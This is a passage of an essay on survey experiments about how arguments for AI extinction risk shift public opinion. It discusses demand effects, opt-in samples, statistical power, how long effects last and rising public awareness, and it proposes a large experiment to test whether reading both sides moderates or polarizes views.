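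Reading about catastrophe does seem to change other attitudes. People think worse of AI in general and perhaps have less faith in safety testing. Many campaigners would welcome only the first change. Researchers could find out whether the loss of faith in testing matters by adding a question about support for mandatory tests to the next experiment.

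## How far can the measured shifts be trusted, and do they last?

The larger shifts are probably real, but some of the smallest could come from participants giving the answer they think the researchers want. Hardly anyone has checked whether the shifts last, and research on other topics suggests that most of the effect disappears within a year. More people have heard the extinction argument since 2023, so the same texts would probably change their views less today.

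### Are participants just being helpful?

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. That guess is easy when they have just read that AI could kill everyone and are then asked to rate their worry about AI.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a randomly chosen group what result the researchers expected. If participants were trying to produce that result, the effects should have been larger in that group, but on average they weren't. In two of the experiments, they told some people that the researchers expected a rise and others that the researchers expected a fall, which made no difference either.

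Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased one experiment's effect by 14 percentage points and another's by 5, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The bonus had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. So some people can give the answers a researcher wants when paid to, but they don't seem to do so without payment.

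About a third of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list without any hint. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect six points larger in the next, though this could be due to chance. Mummolo and Peterson calculate that if the difference was real and came entirely from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, it would inflate an average effect by two or three points on a 100-point scale.

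That worst case would eliminate some of the results on AI. The single sentences in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* moved support by about 2% of the scale, and the short arguments in the AI Impacts survey raised P(doom) by 1.3 points. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by 6 or 7% of the scale, so part of that effect would remain. The pessimistic politician in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues raised the share of people mentioning job losses by 12 percentage points, far more than the worst case could explain.

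de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used a similar method on 11 standard tasks from economics and put the bounds on demand effects at 0.13 standard deviations on average. In the invented experiment with the bicycle article, the argument raised worry by 0.33 standard deviations, so more than half of that would remain. An effect of 0.1 might not exist at all. A recent review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

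This is less reassuring for before-and-after studies, because asking the same question before and after a text makes the study's purpose obvious. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that repeating questions caused little distortion and recommended doing so whenever possible. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey takers. An audience answering questions minutes after meeting the speaker is in a different situation from those survey takers.

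Demand effects could also make rebuttals look more effective than they are. People who read only an extinction argument can guess that the researcher expects them to worry more, while people who read both sides can't easily tell what the researcher expects. If the first group exaggerates its worry and the second doesn't, the difference will be mistaken for an effect of the rebuttal.

*Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses an objection by a researcher named Sood, who thinks the lack of demand effects is due to participants not reading carefully. Mummolo and Peterson's own data fit this, since many people couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. But inattention also lowers the measured effect of persuasion. If a third of participants skip the text and average worry rises by 0.5 points, the people who did read it must have moved by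 0.75 on average.

### Who answers online surveys?

Most of these studies recruited people from opt-in panels such as Prolific, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded such panels from his comparison of polls on AI. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

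Opt-in panels distort experiments less than they distort polls. Careless answers can produce a false result of 20% in a poll, but if each group in an experiment has equally many careless respondents, they mostly shrink the measured difference between groups. Mummolo and Peterson tried to reproduce five effects on opt-in samples, and four came out close to the originals. The more representative Qualtrics sample was, if anything, less attentive than the Mechanical Turk workers.

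A text may also affect panel members differently from everyone else. Weighting can correct part of the resulting bias. Suppose a sample is 74% Biden voters and 26% Trump voters, like the Prolific users Wildeford described, and an extinction argument raises P(doom) by six points among the Biden voters and two among the Trump voters. The unweighted average increase is 5.0 points. If the country is evenly split, weighting the two groups equally gives 4.0 points.

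This correction makes the result depend heavily on a quarter of the sample, so 1,200 people provide only as much precision as about 920 would in a balanced sample.

Weighting also assumes that Trump voters on Prolific resemble Trump voters elsewhere. Rethink Priorities weighted a 2024 British survey by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote, which is about as thorough as such surveys get. But people who answer online questionnaires for money may use AI more than other people do, or may have already taken many surveys about it. Weighting by age or vote cannot correct for that. I would trust these samples to show the direction of an average effect, but much less to show which kinds of people the arguments affect.

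### How many people does it take?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% significance threshold.

If N people split evenly between a text and a control group, the standard error of the difference is 2 ÷ √N, measured in standard deviations. A study reaches 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations:

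N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 3,100

The study needs four times as many people, about 12,500, to detect a difference of 0.1 between the text's effects on believers and doubters as it needs to detect an overall effect of 0.1. Each subgroup contains half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

The table applies these formulas to actual experiments, assuming equal groups and comparing one text with the control. The last two columns are in standard deviations.

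| Study | People compared | Smallest average effect | Smallest difference between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | about 5,700 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | about 2,400 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* | 942 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Roniger | about 600 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Field | about 44 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

Of these experiments, only the one on jobs and wages could reliably detect an average effect of 0.1, and none could reliably detect polarization or moderation that small. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people, all of whom read messages. If half of them had read nothing, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.17.

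Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 300 people per group, an estimate must exceed 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1, the study has a 23% chance of finding it, and any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 1.6 times the true effect. A striking result from a small experiment is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

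Asking about beliefs beforehand is an easy way to reduce the sample size needed. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them removes 49% (0.7²) of the variance. The required samples then fall by about half, to 1,600 for the average effect and 6,400 for the difference between subgroups.

### How long does an effect last?

Slate Star Codex's 2016 experiment seems to be the only one that measured the effect of an extinction argument again weeks later. About two thirds of the effect remained after a month, but the participants were readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, so they may have had reminders. Georgiadis did not investigate duration, according to Otto's summary.

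Persuasion on other subjects fades a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports follow-ups with people who had discussed an issue in writing with an AI or a human persuader. In two of the studies, the AI had moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, and the humans by 7.3. After 5 to 10 months, the effects were 1.9 and 0.4 points, and the humans' effect was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

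In the invented experiment, the argument raised worry by 0.5 points. At the Slate Star Codex rate, 0.33 points would remain after a month. If the effect faded as it did for the AI conversations, about 14% of it, or 0.07 points, would remain after most of a year. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 14,000 people in two groups, or fewer if the researchers had also measured worry beforehand. The remaining effect may be even smaller, because reading an article is usually less involving than a conversation.

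Because the effects of messages fade, it also matters when people hear each side. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages at the same time, or days or weeks apart. Messages received together neutralized each other, as Chong and Druckman had found in earlier work. When time passed between messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the first had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

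Suppose an argument raises a reader's worry by 0.5 points, a third of that increase fades over a month, and a rebuttal then lowers worry by 0.5 points. The reader ends up 0.17 points less worried than at the start, whereas the two texts would have canceled out in a single session. Outside a survey, people rarely read an argument and its rebuttal within ten minutes of each other, so experiments that show people both sides may be weak evidence about a public debate that lasts for years.

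Repetition can offset some of the fading. If someone read a new argument each month, each added 0.5 points, and two thirds of the accumulated effect remained from one month to the next, worry would level off 1.5 points above where it started. This assumes that later arguments work as well as the first, which is doubtful.

### Fewer people are hearing it for the first time

People who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they read it again, whether they accepted or rejected it the first time. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment. Suppose an argument adds five points to P(doom) among people who have never seen it and nothing among everyone else. If 93% of a sample are new to it, the average effect is nearly 4.7 points. If 66% are new to it, the average effect is 3.3 points, even though the argument is just as persuasive to those people.

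Those percentages come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The observatory surveys about 300 American adults at a time on Prolific, asking them about three possible causes of human extinction.

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% |

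With 300 people surveyed, the 34% figure has a 95% interval of about 29% to 39%. Chance could easily produce the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 24% to 34%. The observatory thinks awareness is now growing faster, perhaps because of advances in AI and news that summer about rogue AI systems, but five imprecise estimates can't establish that. Otto, who reported the 24% result, calls the method rough and says some answers are obviously inconsistent.

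The question also measures what comes to mind rather than what people know. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, an estimated 9% named AI unprompted, but around 17% had chosen it from a list in an earlier YouGov poll. Someone who knows the extinction argument well but fears nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more will leave AI out, while someone who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film. The share of people who could explain the argument might therefore be above or below 34%.

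The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Because the question said "could potentially", people could express concern even if they thought the threat unlikely, and the poll did not ask how likely they thought it was. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. An AP-NORC poll the following week found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

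Roser's comparison covers five surveys from March to October 2026, all based on random samples. In every survey, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle. In Pew's 2021 survey, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. These questions ask about AI in general, so they provide context for opinion on extinction but don't measure it.

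Liberals and conservatives have also diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). An experiment run today would therefore start with a gap between the two groups that was small in 2023.

### Would the 2023 and 2024 effects recur?

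The shifts would probably go in the same direction today but be smaller. In April 2024, between the first two of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, 15% of the observatory's sample named AI. If the headlines could move only people who didn't name it, and their share has fallen from 85% to 66%, the headlines' effect would fall from 0.25 points to about 0.19. A new study of the same size couldn't reliably tell those figures apart.

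Some measures also leave little room for concern to rise. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it could have risen by seven points at most. A national sample starts further from the maximum, but Quinnipiac's scale still can't record an increase for anyone who is already "very concerned."

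A new text might shift concern more than an old one, since it can describe things AI systems have done. But the control group will have seen the same news, so an experiment today measures the effect of adding one more warning to the many that participants have already seen. A result near zero could mean that the argument is weak or that it had already persuaded participants before the experiment.

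Rebuttals may have become more effective for the same reasons. In 2022 few people had extinction in mind, so there was little concern for a rebuttal to reduce. There is more now, and readers who have heard many warnings may find the rebuttals less familiar than the argument.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could settle most of these questions with one experiment. About three weeks before showing participants any arguments, they would ask a randomly recruited national panel for their P(doom) and how worried they are about AI extinction and several present harms, as part of a survey on many topics. The delay would make it less obvious that the later questions test whether people changed their minds.

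Each person would then read two texts of equal length:

- an extinction argument and an irrelevant article
- a rebuttal and an irrelevant article
- the argument and the rebuttal
- two irrelevant articles, as a placebo

The study would randomly assign participants to groups and randomize the order of the texts. It should use several arguments, each with a rebuttal that answers it, and people who aren't participants should rate the strength of these texts in advance.

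Afterwards, participants would type in their P(doom) rather than use sliders or buttons, which affect the answers. They would rate their worry about each harm again, then rank extinction, bias, misinformation, job losses and harm to children, with no ties allowed. To measure behavior, the survey could ask them to divide $5 between themselves and several charities, including one that fights AI discrimination. To check for demand effects, it could tell a small random share of participants that the researchers expected worry to rise, and another share that the researchers expected it to fall.

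Everyone would answer the same questions again a month later. If people frightened by the texts returned more often than people bored by them, the effect would seem to last longer than it did, so the researchers should compare return rates across the four groups.

Given the earlier measurement, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects on believers and doubters requires about 3,200 people in each of the two-sided and placebo groups. Four groups of this size would total 12,800 people. If a fifth of participants drop out before the follow-up, the study would need to start with 16,000, somewhat more than Battiston and colleagues recruited.

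The main test would be whether the gap between believers and doubters differed between the two-sided and placebo groups. Suppose believers had originally averaged 60% and doubters 10%, and random variation alone had brought the placebo group's averages closer together:

| Result | Believers | Doubters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 56% | 13% | 43 points |
| Both sides: moderation | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
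| Both sides: no change in the gap | 52% | 9% | 43 points |
| Both sides: polarization | 60% | 9% | 51 points |

In the third row, the rebuttal was stronger and everyone became less worried, but the two camps disagreed as much as before. If views hadn't moved, the two-sided group would have matched the placebo group at 56% and 13%.

The researchers should decide beforehand how large a change in the gap would matter, say three points. If P(doom) has a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 1.8 points either way. An interval entirely below −3 would show meaningful moderation, and one entirely above +3 would show meaningful polarization. An interval entirely between −3 and +3 would show that any change was too small to matter, which no AI study has yet been able to do, and any other interval would be inconclusive.

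If people who read only the argument gave a lower P(doom) than the placebo group, the argument would have backfired. If they also worried less about present harms and gave less to the charity that fights discrimination, that would be the first solid support for the distraction hypothesis. It would be weaker evidence if present harms only dropped in the rankings. The group that read only the rebuttal would show whether mentioning extinction to dismiss it makes people more worried.

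Suppose the gap was 35 points right after people read the texts and 38 a month later, while the placebo group's gap stayed at 43. Reading both sides would then have brought people closer together for at least a few weeks. If the gap had returned to 43 after a month, the texts would probably have changed little beyond the answers people gave that day.
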